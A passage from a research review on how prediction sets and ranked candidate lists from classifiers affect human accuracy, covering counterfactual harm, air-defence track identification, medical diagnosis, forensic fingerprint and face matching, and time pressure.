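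Interventional monotonicity, the weaker form, holds if removing wrong labels from a set never lowers the share of people who pick the right label. An experimenter can test this by showing different people different sets for the same photograph. Counterfactual monotonicity holds if anyone who picked the right label from one set would also have picked it from a shorter set that still contained it. Nobody can test this directly, because each person can see a photograph for the first time with only one set.

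Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the weaker form by sorting the photographs into five groups according to how hard people found them. In the three hardest groups, people were more accurate with smaller sets. On the easier photographs, they were almost always right, whatever the set size.

This supports the assumption, but there were too few answers to check it for individual photographs. The averages for small sets also include only photographs whose true label the classifier ranked highly, because a set with fewer than five labels can't contain a true label ranked fifth. Those photographs may have been easier for people too. Monotonicity could also fail if people took a long set as a warning to look more closely.

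The stronger form makes it much quicker to find the best $\alpha$. Suppose the hard track is an airliner, and a crew member picks "airliner" from the set {fighter, airliner, helicopter}. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the same person would also have been right with {fighter, airliner}, and would have been wrong with {fighter} because it leaves out the right answer. One correct answer therefore determines the result for every smaller set. If the person had chosen wrongly from the three-class set, they would also have been wrong with the four-class set.

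With 120 calibration cases there are 120 possible thresholds, and trying each once would take 120 answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez always test the middle threshold of those still unsettled. Each answer settles at least about half of them, so about seven answers are enough. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez scrambled the recorded answers so that shorter sets were no longer reliably easier, one version of the search still found a threshold whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

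This search needs the true label after every answer. A navy could supply it in training with recorded tracks, but often not during operations.

### Counterfactual harm

A strict display can raise average accuracy and still make some people wrong who would have been right alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm and measure how often it happens. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the person's unaided answer, $Y$ the true class and $C(X)$ the set. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the average harm is

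$$H = \mathbb{P}\bigl(\hat{Y} = Y \text{ and } Y \notin C(X)\bigr)$$

A person who would choose the true class from the full list would also choose it from any set that contains it. A set can therefore cause harm only by omitting the true class when the person would have chosen it. Harm can't be more frequent than these omissions, so 99% coverage limits it to at most 1% of cases.

The operator in the earlier example is right on 80 of 100 tracks unaided, and the sets contain the true class on 90, with errors unrelated to hers. A strict display would make her wrong on 8 tracks that she would have classified correctly without it. She would keep her other 72 correct answers and might gain some of the 18 tracks where she was wrong but the set contains the true class. If she gained 15, her accuracy would rise from 80% to 87%, but the eight errors caused by the display would not be visible in that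 average.

If only the weaker, testable form of monotonicity holds, the harm lies between two limits:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y,\, Y \notin C(X)) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y,\, Y \notin C(X)) + \mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} \ne Y,\, Y \in C(X))$$

The upper limit allows for people who were right alone but choose wrongly from a good set. Since people on average do no worse with a good set, every such loss must come with at least one gain by someone who was wrong alone. In the example, a gain is possible on only 18 tracks, so there can be at most 18 extra losses. The harm is therefore between 8% and 26%, too wide a range to be very useful. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the lower and upper limits was also often large in their data.

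Both limits depend only on people's unaided answers, so a designer can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. To keep harm below a chosen limit, the designer counts the calibration cases on which the person was right and the set omits the true class. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the sets are long enough if

$$\frac{\text{harmful cases} + 1}{n + 1} \le \text{limit}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, up to nine may be harmful. With 120 cases, none may be.

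Straitouri and colleagues applied this to distorted photographs like those in the 2,751-person study, using five classifiers that were between 69% and 85% accurate. Every strict display did some harm unless it listed all 16 labels, which gave no help. For all five classifiers, the settings that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. These results come from a mathematical model of how people choose from a set. When the researchers repeated the analysis for one classifier with the 2,751 participants' answers, the accuracies differed from the model's, but there was again a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

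### Sets built around people's mistakes

Conformal sets contain the classes that the classifier scores highest, but people may have trouble telling those classes apart. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example that a different set can be more helpful. The example has three labels, which could stand for types of aircraft. A calibrated classifier gives airliner 0.40, fighter 0.35 and drone 0.25. When the object is an airliner, people pick each type a third of the time. They recognise fighters and drones 60% of the time and mistake them for airliners the other 40%, so they never confuse fighters with drones.

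With all three types on the list, the crew's accuracy is

$$0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.35 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.6 \approx 0.49$$

If the display offers only fighter and drone, the crew identifies every fighter and every drone correctly, so its accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25, or 0.60. No conformal method that adds classes in order of their scores can produce this set, because the set leaves out the class with the highest score. Such a method could produce only {airliner}, {airliner, fighter} or the set of all three types, which give accuracies of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.49.

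The most accurate display in this example would make the crew misidentify every airliner, the most common type. An 11-point gain in accuracy would justify this in a task where all errors are equally bad, but it would be indefensible for an air-defence crew.

De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every long list of labels. Short lists are not a problem. Four classes have 15 possible sets and 16 classes have 65,535, and a computer can check them all. For longer lists, they propose a greedy algorithm, which adds labels one at a time and at each step takes the one that most improves the estimated accuracy of the person's answer. The estimate for a set $S$ is the same calculation as above:

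$$\hat{g}(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} f_y(x)\, \frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y' \in S} C_{y'y}}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, and $C_{y'y}$ is how often people working alone answer $y'$ when the truth is $y$. The estimated accuracy is never lower than that of a conformal set built from the same ranking. The table shows results on photographs with 16 possible labels, for simulated people whose mistakes match those of real participants.

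| Distortion level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Conformal sets already provide most of the benefit. The greedy sets add at most 1.4 points, and at the first three levels the difference is no larger than the typical variation between runs. The simulated people also chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, which real people won't. However, the researchers gave the conformal sets an advantage a designer wouldn't have, by using whichever $\alpha$ worked best on the test photographs.

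The gain was larger for people who made more mistakes. In an artificial task with ten labels and a classifier that was right 70% of the time, simulated people who were right 38.2% of the time on their own were right 78.2% of the time with greedy sets and 73.4% with the best conformal sets. De Toni and colleagues traced the improvement to pairs of labels that people confuse. For the labels they examined, greedy sets were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the one that people most often mistake for it, even though the sets were larger overall.

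The algorithm therefore tends to have the classifier make the distinctions that people find difficult. If crews often mistook airliners for military transports, a display using this algorithm would usually show only one of the two. A crew that saw "transport" without "airliner" would have no sign that the classifier had already made the most important choice.

### Several people and one set

Several people on a ship or in an air-defence battery could look at the same track. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* extends the strict design to groups. Everyone first answers unaided. An algorithm then uses the conformal set and a record of each person's past mistakes to decide whose judgment to use on this case. It drops anyone whose first answer is outside the set. The remaining people answer again, choosing from the set, and the majority decides.

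In a simulation using recorded labels for ordinary photographs in ten classes, this method was right 98.48% of the time with five people. A single person choosing from a conformal set was right 97.70% of the time, the classifier alone 96.29%, and a single unaided person about 95.24%. An earlier method that combines several people's answers with the classifier's scores reached 97.93%, so most of the gain over one unaided person doesn't depend on the strict sets.

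The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Members of a crew see the same screens and hear each other talk, so they may well make the same mistake, which would make a majority vote much less useful. Answering twice also takes time. Because the algorithm drops people who disagree with the set, it would ignore the one crew member who had correctly seen an airliner that the classifier missed.

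### Strict displays for costly decisions

The case for strict displays is based on average accuracy, which counts every error the same, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of harm does too. The losses used earlier assign a loss of 100 to firing on an airliner and 50 to holding fire on a missile. Suppose that in 1,000 tracks, a crew with a strict display mistakes 40 airliners for missiles and 20 missiles for airliners, while a crew with a lenient display mistakes 10 airliners for missiles and 70 missiles for airliners. A designer choosing by accuracy would pick the strict display, which leads to 60 errors rather than 80. But if the crew always acts on its answer, the total loss is 5,000 with the strict display and 4,500 with the lenient one.

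The participants in the 2,751-person study were also not specialists. They were less accurate than the classifier, so they could gain much more from a shortlist than they could lose. If the sets have 95% coverage and people's errors are unrelated to whether a set omits the correct label, someone who is right 76% of the time alone would lose 38 correct answers to omissions over 1,000 cases and could gain up to 228. A specialist who is right 93% of the time alone would lose about 47 and could gain at most 67, and would reach 67 only by always choosing the correct label when the set includes it.

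Even this may be too favourable to strict displays, because the participants had only the photographs given to the classifier. An operator with information the classifier lacks, such as an overheard radio call, may be right on some of the tracks where the set is wrong, and a strict display would prevent her from giving the correct answer.

Changed conditions make this worse. For one type of blur that Zhang and colleagues used, coverage was only 72%, so with a strict display, people could have been right on at most 72% of those photographs, even if the objects were obvious to them.

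Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to the automation that stops pilots from taking certain actions in flight. The comparison is imperfect, because a strict display restricts how the crew can label an object but not how the crew can act. A crew that believes a track is an airliner, but can enter only "fighter" or "drone", could still hold fire if its rules allowed that. Other units might then receive the wrong label, however, and they would see nothing else from the crew.

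A compromise would be a "none of these" button that marks the track as unidentified and prompts the crew to query it. The "Other" option in the 2,751-person study instead led people to the remaining labels and asked them to choose one. The button would help only if crews noticed that a set was wrong, and strict displays are meant to spare them that judgment.

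## Studies of doctors and forensic examiners working from candidate lists

The volunteers in those experiments had no special training, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Doctors and forensic examiners have used ranked lists of candidates from software to make decisions with real consequences, such as whether to remove a mole or whether a passport applicant already holds a passport in another name. Fingerprint and face examiners can also reject every candidate, so studies of their work give some evidence about whether trained people notice when the right answer is missing from the list.

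### Four kinds of help with a skin diagnosis

Jain, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, tested a tool that lists skin conditions matching a patient's photographs and medical history. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners, who often see such patients before a dermatologist does, used the tool. They worked on 1,047 past cases covering 120 conditions, according to a follow-up, *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*. Jain and colleagues concluded that the tool could help non-specialists, but they didn't set out to test whether a list works better than other ways of showing the same output.

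In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared ways of displaying diagnostic help. Their classifier sorted close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and 169 of them were board-certified dermatologists. They worked through batches of 28 photographs, four for each diagnosis. They diagnosed every photograph twice, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

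| Help on the second look | Effect on accuracy | Average time for the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Classifier's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar photographs with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

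People who saw the malignancy score or the similar photographs also had a second look, and they did no better, so looking twice probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself. The times leave out the average of 5.6 seconds that people had already spent on the unaided answer, so a diagnosis with scores took about ten seconds in all.

Tschandl and colleagues think the malignancy score failed because it didn't fit the task. It might help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it can't distinguish one malignant diagnosis from another. A crew whose display showed only the probability that a track was hostile would have the same trouble identifying the type of object.

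The successful display ranked all seven diagnoses with their scores, so the correct one was always on the screen and people could see how far the leading diagnosis was ahead of the others. This is good evidence for showing scores with the alternatives, at least when there are only seven, but it isn't evidence about prediction sets that leave some diagnoses out.

Tschandl and colleagues found a clear advantage over the classifier alone when they combined its scores with the answers of several people. Accuracy was 81.0%, against 76.9% for the classifier on the same photographs. An advantage for individuals is doubtful, although the abstract describes the combination of person and machine as more accurate than either alone. People using the classifier's scores reached 77.0%, while the classifier's average accuracy over the seven diagnoses was 77.7%, which is the fair comparison because the batches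 had equal numbers of each diagnosis.

### Experts and false scores

People with less experience tended to gain more from the scores. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the scores, while the experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points on lesions they had been unsure about. On lesions they had been confident about, the change was −0.7 points (confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4).

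Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a confident expert should ignore the scores or work without them, which would be convenient for a crew with little time. However, the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. That may work when people can take as long as they like, but an operator who has ten seconds will answer quickly whether or not she is confident.

The researchers then gave 155 people some photographs with false scores. They had moved the highest score from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. The median person's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with genuine scores and fell by 6.3 points with false ones. More experienced people needed the classifier less, but the false scores misled experts too.

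When people changed a diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the one the classifier ranked first. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the classifier's first choice, it was usually ranked second or third. Listing alternatives might therefore help people keep a correct answer. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma and sees it ranked second learns that the classifier's output gives it some support, whereas a single label would show her only a different diagnosis. However, the researchers didn't vary the ranks at random. The photographs may have given better evidence for the diagnoses ranked second and third than for lower-ranked ones, and people might have kept those diagnoses even without seeing the list.

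A smaller test was closer to clinical practice. Eleven doctors reassessed lesions they had earlier examined in person, without being told that the patients were their own. With the classifier's scores, they diagnosed 75.0% correctly, up from 55.6% in the clinic. They also changed 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions from removal to monitoring, and did not leave more malignant lesions in place. But no comparison group reassessed the cases without the scores. The researchers had also picked only lesions that surgeons eventually removed, so changed decisions were likely to favour less surgery.

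### Diagnosis lists from a language model

Doctors routinely write ranked lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness, called differential diagnoses, and shorten them as test results arrive. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a medical version of Google's PaLM 2, a language model now several generations old, could improve these lists.

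Twenty internal medicine physicians worked on 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians read each case, and each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works. The other could also use a language model, and usually began by asking it for the ten most likely diagnoses.

| | Correct diagnosis first on the list | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
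|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The doctors' lists included the correct diagnosis about seven percentage points more often with the model than with search (p = 0.03), but put it first only about one point more often. Having the right condition on the list could be very valuable if the doctor will order tests to distinguish the candidates. If the doctor has to treat the most likely condition immediately, the model is hardly better than a search engine. Similarly, a candidate list could help a crew more when it can query a track than when it must engage or hold at once.

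Longer lists explain some of the gain. Doctors with the model listed 7.6 diagnoses on average and those with search listed 6.9, and each extra diagnosis is another chance to include the right one. But the comparison may understate the model's effect, because the model group did worse before getting help. Specialist graders found the exact diagnosis in 29% of the model group's unaided lists and 37% of the search group's. With the model's help, the model group's figure rose to 49%.

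The doctors also left out correct diagnoses that the model could supply. Its lists contained the right answer in 59.1% of cases, so the doctors would have done better copying them than revising them. The doctors could see scans and tables of laboratory results that the model never received, but this extra information didn't make up for the errors they introduced.

The cases were chosen for their difficulty and written up with enough clues for a specialist to solve them. Doctors also put about three questions per case to the model, so its effect can't be attributed to the list alone. Revising a list took just over seven minutes in both groups.

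ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) describes a later trial with 2,345 members of the public. The same interface showed some people a classifier's list of suggestions and others a list that dermatologists had compiled.

### Conformal sets in medicine

Trials of doctors diagnosing from conformal sets are hard to find. Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a clear account of how such sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) proposed randomised trials with radiologists as future work, to measure accuracy and decision time.

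Medical researchers have mostly tested the sets on data. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the conformal set contained the correct class in 79.7% of the cases where the top label was wrong. In one breast cancer case, the set had three members and showed that the tumour's HER2 status was uncertain. HER2 is a protein that affects the choice of treatment, and a doctor could respond to the uncertainty by ordering another test.

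Doctors with nothing else to go on could use the sets to correct at most 79.7% of the classifier's errors. If they chose the right label in half of those cases, they would correct about 40% of the errors. They might also introduce new errors by choosing a wrong label when the classifier's top label was right, since wrong choices from good sets were common in the online emotion task.

In medicine, a candidate list can work well on average but fail on the cases that matter most. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review of research from 2003 to 2025, describes a test of a consumer app in India. The app's top three suggestions included the right condition 86.1% of the time across 12 categories, but its top sensitivity for malignant tumours was only 10%.

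Confirming a strict limit on severe errors requires many severe cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method for limiting severe errors in the actions that follow from a prediction set. In tests on three collections of medical images, the evidence supported an overall limit of 5% for two collections but a limit of 1% for none. Even a perfect record on the available severe cases would not have been enough to support the 1% limit.

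If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. For an error rate of 5%, 59 cases are enough. A designer who makes several claims at once needs more cases for each one. A navy would need at least 299 recorded airliner tracks without a failure to show that its prediction sets lead crews to fire on fewer than 1% of airliners.

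### Where a fingerprint stands in the list

Forensic laboratories have routinely used candidate lists for many years. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a crime scene mark with a database that may hold tens of millions of prints. It returns the most similar prints, ranked and scored, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches.

A candidate's place in the list can change how people judge it, which is called a position effect. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested this on 23 working examiners, who received altered lists as part of their normal casework and didn't know they were in a study. This made the test unusually realistic, because people who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than usual.

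For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) made five versions of the candidate list for each of 160 fingerprint marks of medium or low quality. The matching print was first, near the top, near the bottom, last or missing. Most examiners received the version without a match, because most real searches don't find one. Half the lists had ten candidates and half had twenty, so each examiner made 2,400 comparisons. For every candidate, the examiner had to answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive".

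The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. When they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even when the true match was further down. Position had the strongest effect when examiners spent little time on a comparison. Changing the scores had no effect on their decisions.

It is reasonable for an examiner to favour the first candidate somewhat. An AFIS puts the most similar print at the top, so starting there makes sense when she is short of time. But the ranking is based on the same ridges that she then compares, so if she treats a high rank as a further reason to declare a match, she counts the same evidence twice.

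The link with time is less certain than the effect itself because the researchers didn't set time limits. Examiners may have hurried over comparisons that looked easy, or spent longer when they already had doubts. Even so, a hurried operator may read the end of a list less carefully than the start.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, discuss hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, a remedy that some fingerprint examiners support. The system could reveal the ranking after the examiner records a decision, and log any change. Shuffling does little harm when someone has to compare all twenty prints anyway, but it would remove the most useful information on the screen for someone who has time to consider only two or three candidates.

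A conformal set is unordered, but any display lists its members in some order. Of the two large online trials, only Zhang and colleagues' listed the most likely classes first, so differences between the results could be partly due to order as well as length.

### Choosing a face when the right one is missing

Candidate lists can also lead people to pick the most similar candidate when the true match is absent. A search system returns its closest results whether or not the database contains the person, and some of those results can look convincing. Dror and Wertheim mention that investigators attributed a fingerprint to the wrong man after the Madrid train bombings. The two prints were remarkably similar, and it had taken a search of tens of millions of prints to find such a close resemblance.

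White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied face recognition at the Australian Passport Office, which uses it to look for people applying under a false name. For each applicant's photograph, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or answer that none of the eight matched.

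| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as one of several duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The ordinary passport staff checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs but did no better than untrained people. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, though it would have missed every fraud. Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% and was unrelated to years of service. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had also found no benefit from experience when officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them.

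Participants had 18 seconds per list, but this limit probably doesn't explain many of the errors. In an earlier experiment without a limit for each list, students took about ten seconds on average and were right on only 39% to 45% of lists, depending on the age of the person in the photograph. The faces were hard to match because passport photographs of the same person were often six to ten years apart, and the software had selected strangers who resembled that person.

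The specialists were better mainly at rejecting wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, the specialists were about 20 percentage points less likely than the others to choose someone else, but just as likely to say the applicant wasn't there. When the applicant was missing, they were also less likely to pick a stranger. White and colleagues can't say whether this came from training, from working alongside other specialists, or from natural ability that led these people into the job. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven specialists.

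Real lists contain a match far less than half the time. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Suppose an officer wrongly picks someone from only 5% of the lists without a match. Out of 400 applications, the officer would raise about 20 false alarms and catch at most one real fraud, so fewer than one in twenty picks would be right.

Stewart and Kukucka measured the tendency to pick someone more directly, by asking 149 members of the public to compare a suspect's photograph with those of three candidates. The suspect was never among the three, and people could always answer "none of them". Even so, 74% picked an innocent man in the first task and 57% did in the second. In the first task, randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 changed how similar the faces seemed to people, but hardly affected whom they picked. In the second, the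 researchers described one man, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes, and he received 51% of the picks, against 26% and 23% for the other two.

A wrong suggestion can also be worse than none. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, sometimes with a machine's answer shown beside the photographs. They were generally less accurate with a wrong answer than with an "unresolved" label that left the decision to them.

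### From examiners to military operators

Military operators may not handle candidate lists better than online volunteers, despite their training. The passport staff were trained and did the task every day, but they were no more accurate than students. White and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had improved face matching by telling people whether they were right. Passport officers seldom find out about a fraud they missed, and military crews often lack such feedback outside training, so years on duty may teach either group very little.

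The medical results depend more on time. A doctor with seven minutes can read ten diagnoses, ask questions about them and plan tests. Decisions in the skin and face studies took roughly five to twenty seconds, so those studies are a better guide to hurried work, but nobody in them had to watch other patients or applicants at the same time. The position effect seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to a hurried crew, since it was strongest in the quickest comparisons.

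The truth is missing from the list far more often in passport work than it should be with conformal sets. A passport officer may see hundreds of lists in a row without a match. With 90% conformal sets, and conditions like those of calibration, the true class would be missing on about one track in ten. The passport results may still be relevant, because rarity can also cause errors when the truth is usually on the list. White and colleagues cite laboratory work on photo-ID checks in which people became worse at spotting false identities when these made up only 10% of cases. An operator used to seeing the true class in the set may likewise be poorly prepared to doubt a set that lacks it.

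Some of the examiners' difficulty comes from the size of their databases. A search through a million faces will find close resemblances to almost anyone, while a classifier with four types of aircraft can offer only three wrong answers, some of them easy to rule out. A system that distinguishes hundreds of vehicle types is more comparable to face recognition. So is a case where the object belongs to no class on the list, because then every candidate is wrong.

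The forensic remedy of withholding background information doesn't suit a crew. A court considers both the examiner's opinion of the fingerprint and the suspect's criminal record, so it needs the opinion to be independent of the record. Otherwise it could count the record twice. A crew has to combine the evidence itself, so hiding an overheard radio call from an operator could remove her best reason for overruling the display.

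## Experiments on time pressure and longer lists

Most participants in the trials so far had no time limit. An operator with only a few seconds needs some of them to read the display, and a longer list takes longer to read. The extra time depends on whether she only has to recognise the right label or has to compare the labels with each other.

### How choice time grows with the number of options

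The Hick-Hyman law, named after two psychologists who published their experiments in the early 1950s, relates reaction time to the number of options. For $n$ equally likely options, the average time is

$$T = a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $a$ is the time to respond when there is nothing to choose, and $b$ is the extra time for each doubling of the options. In Hick's experiment, one of ten lamps lit up and the participant pressed the matching key, with one key under each finger. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research for interface designers in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* and put $b$ at about 0.2 seconds in that experiment.

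Reading and comparing labels takes longer. Liu and colleagues point out that the time to check items one by one grows in proportion to their number, and the time to compare every pair grows roughly with the square of that number, because $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The table uses invented values of 0.2 seconds for both $a$ and $b$, and 0.5 seconds to read a label or compare a pair.

| Labels | Hick-Hyman law | Reading every label | Reading every label and comparing every pair |
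|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 4 | 0.6 s | 2.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 8 | 0.8 s | 4.0 s | 18.0 s |

Few people would compare all 28 pairs in a list of eight. Someone who kept the better candidate after each comparison would need only seven, taking 7.5 seconds in total. That is still about nine times as long as the law predicts.

The law predicts so little time because Hick's task involved almost no deliberation. He had practised more than 8,000 times, and the lamp showed clearly which key was correct. An operator who sees "fighter, airliner" has to remember what each would look like on the radar and check that against the track. She takes longer still if she has to work out what an unfamiliar vehicle name refers to. In one study of simple responses, two months of practice cut the time added by each doubling of the number of choices from 0.073 to 0.023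 seconds, but practice may help less when the evidence is ambiguous.

In the formula, $n$ is the number of possible answers, which may differ from the number of labels on the screen. If a strict display shows two labels, $n$ is 2, but with a lenient display $n$ may be larger because the operator may also consider classes that aren't shown.

### Exposure, deadlines and workload

"Time pressure" can refer to at least three conditions. An operator has a brief exposure if a vehicle drives behind a building after one second, though she may have minutes to decide what it was. She has a deadline if a missile will arrive in 30 seconds, though its track may stay on her screen throughout. She has a high workload if she must attend to ten tracks at once, even if none is urgent by itself.

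Brief exposure and deadlines can both reduce accuracy. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* summarises earlier studies of people matching faces without a machine. In one, people were about 60% accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, and close to 90% accurate when they saw them for two seconds or with no time limit. In another, people were less accurate when they had to answer within two seconds than when they had eight or ten.

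Brief exposures and deadlines affect the use of a candidate list differently. After a brief exposure, as in Cresswell and colleagues' object task, the image is gone and only the list remains, so reading it takes no time away from the evidence. Under a deadline, reading the list leaves less time to examine the track. Results from brief exposures may therefore overstate how useful lists would be to a crew working to a deadline.

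When workload is high, time spent on one track's list delays work on the others. The operator must also decide which track to look at first, a decision that none of the list experiments described earlier included.

### Machine advice under a deadline

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed results on deadlines. Online volunteers solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The machine recommended the best medicine on 60% of the puzzles, an inferior one on 20% and a wrong one on 20%, for an average score of 0.7. Each recommendation came with a short reason that the volunteers could check.

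Some of the 316 people in the main experiment worked for 20 minutes without a timer. Others saw one timer for the whole session and another for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero, but people could still answer. "Bad advice copied" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people gave as their own answer.

| Machine's advice | Score, no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer / timer | Bad advice copied, no timer / timer |
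|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure increased the copying of bad advice (p = 0.008). The average score fell by only three points, though, compared with 15 for people without advice. Following the advice was a reasonable way to save time in this task, because most recommendations were right and half of the bad ones still earned half a point. Air defence has no equivalent of partial credit when a crew accepts the label "missile" for an airliner.

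Swaroop and colleagues call this copying "over-reliance", but their measure is broader than the definition used earlier. It includes puzzles on which a person would have made the same mistake without the advice, and people under time pressure probably make more of those mistakes. Some of the 18-point rise may therefore not be due to the advice.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant rise (p = 0.13). Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and people tended to keep working quickly after the timer was removed. This made the two conditions harder to compare, so the researchers then assigned each person to only one. It also suggests that habits formed under time pressure can persist when people have time to be careful.

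Some people copied the machine's advice much more than others. Those who often copied bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without a timer. The half who copied less scored higher than both the machine alone and people without advice, but the half who copied more did not reliably beat the machine. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavy copiers scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted who would copy heavily, so a navy would probably have to identify these people by watching them work.

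#### When pressure lowers reliance

Time pressure can also make people follow a machine less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer on their own first, then showed them the machine's suggestion and let them change their answer. They separately varied the time for the first look and for the final decision. People were less likely to follow the machine when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task.

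One explanation that could reconcile the two studies is that reconsidering takes time, so people in a hurry keep whichever answer they have first. That answer is often the machine's if the advice comes at the start, and their own if it comes later. Swaroop and colleagues describe a similar tendency, called anchoring, in which people under pressure stop adjusting too early. Their results fit this explanation only partly, because people under pressure copied late advice slightly more, not less. But the timers put pressure on both the first answer and the revision, so the two effects could have offset each other.

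In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) found that the order of advice also mattered in a luggage-screening task. People had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray. The shorter time made their decisions worse, and the machine's advice reduced this harm only if it came after their own assessment. People working with the machine mostly did worse than the machine would have done alone. Because the limit applied to inspecting the X-ray, some of the harm may have come from seeing less of the image rather than from having to answer quickly.

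Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people a task closer to military work, in which they accepted or rejected a machine's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, people noticed fewer of the machine's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. The face-matching study mentioned above also found that time pressure increased reliance.

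Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to answer, and the next case began automatically if they didn't. In half of the conditions, they saw a machine's recommendation after reading the scenario. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average feeling of responsibility was 69 with the machine and 75 without it. It was 71 with the short deadline and 73 with the long one.

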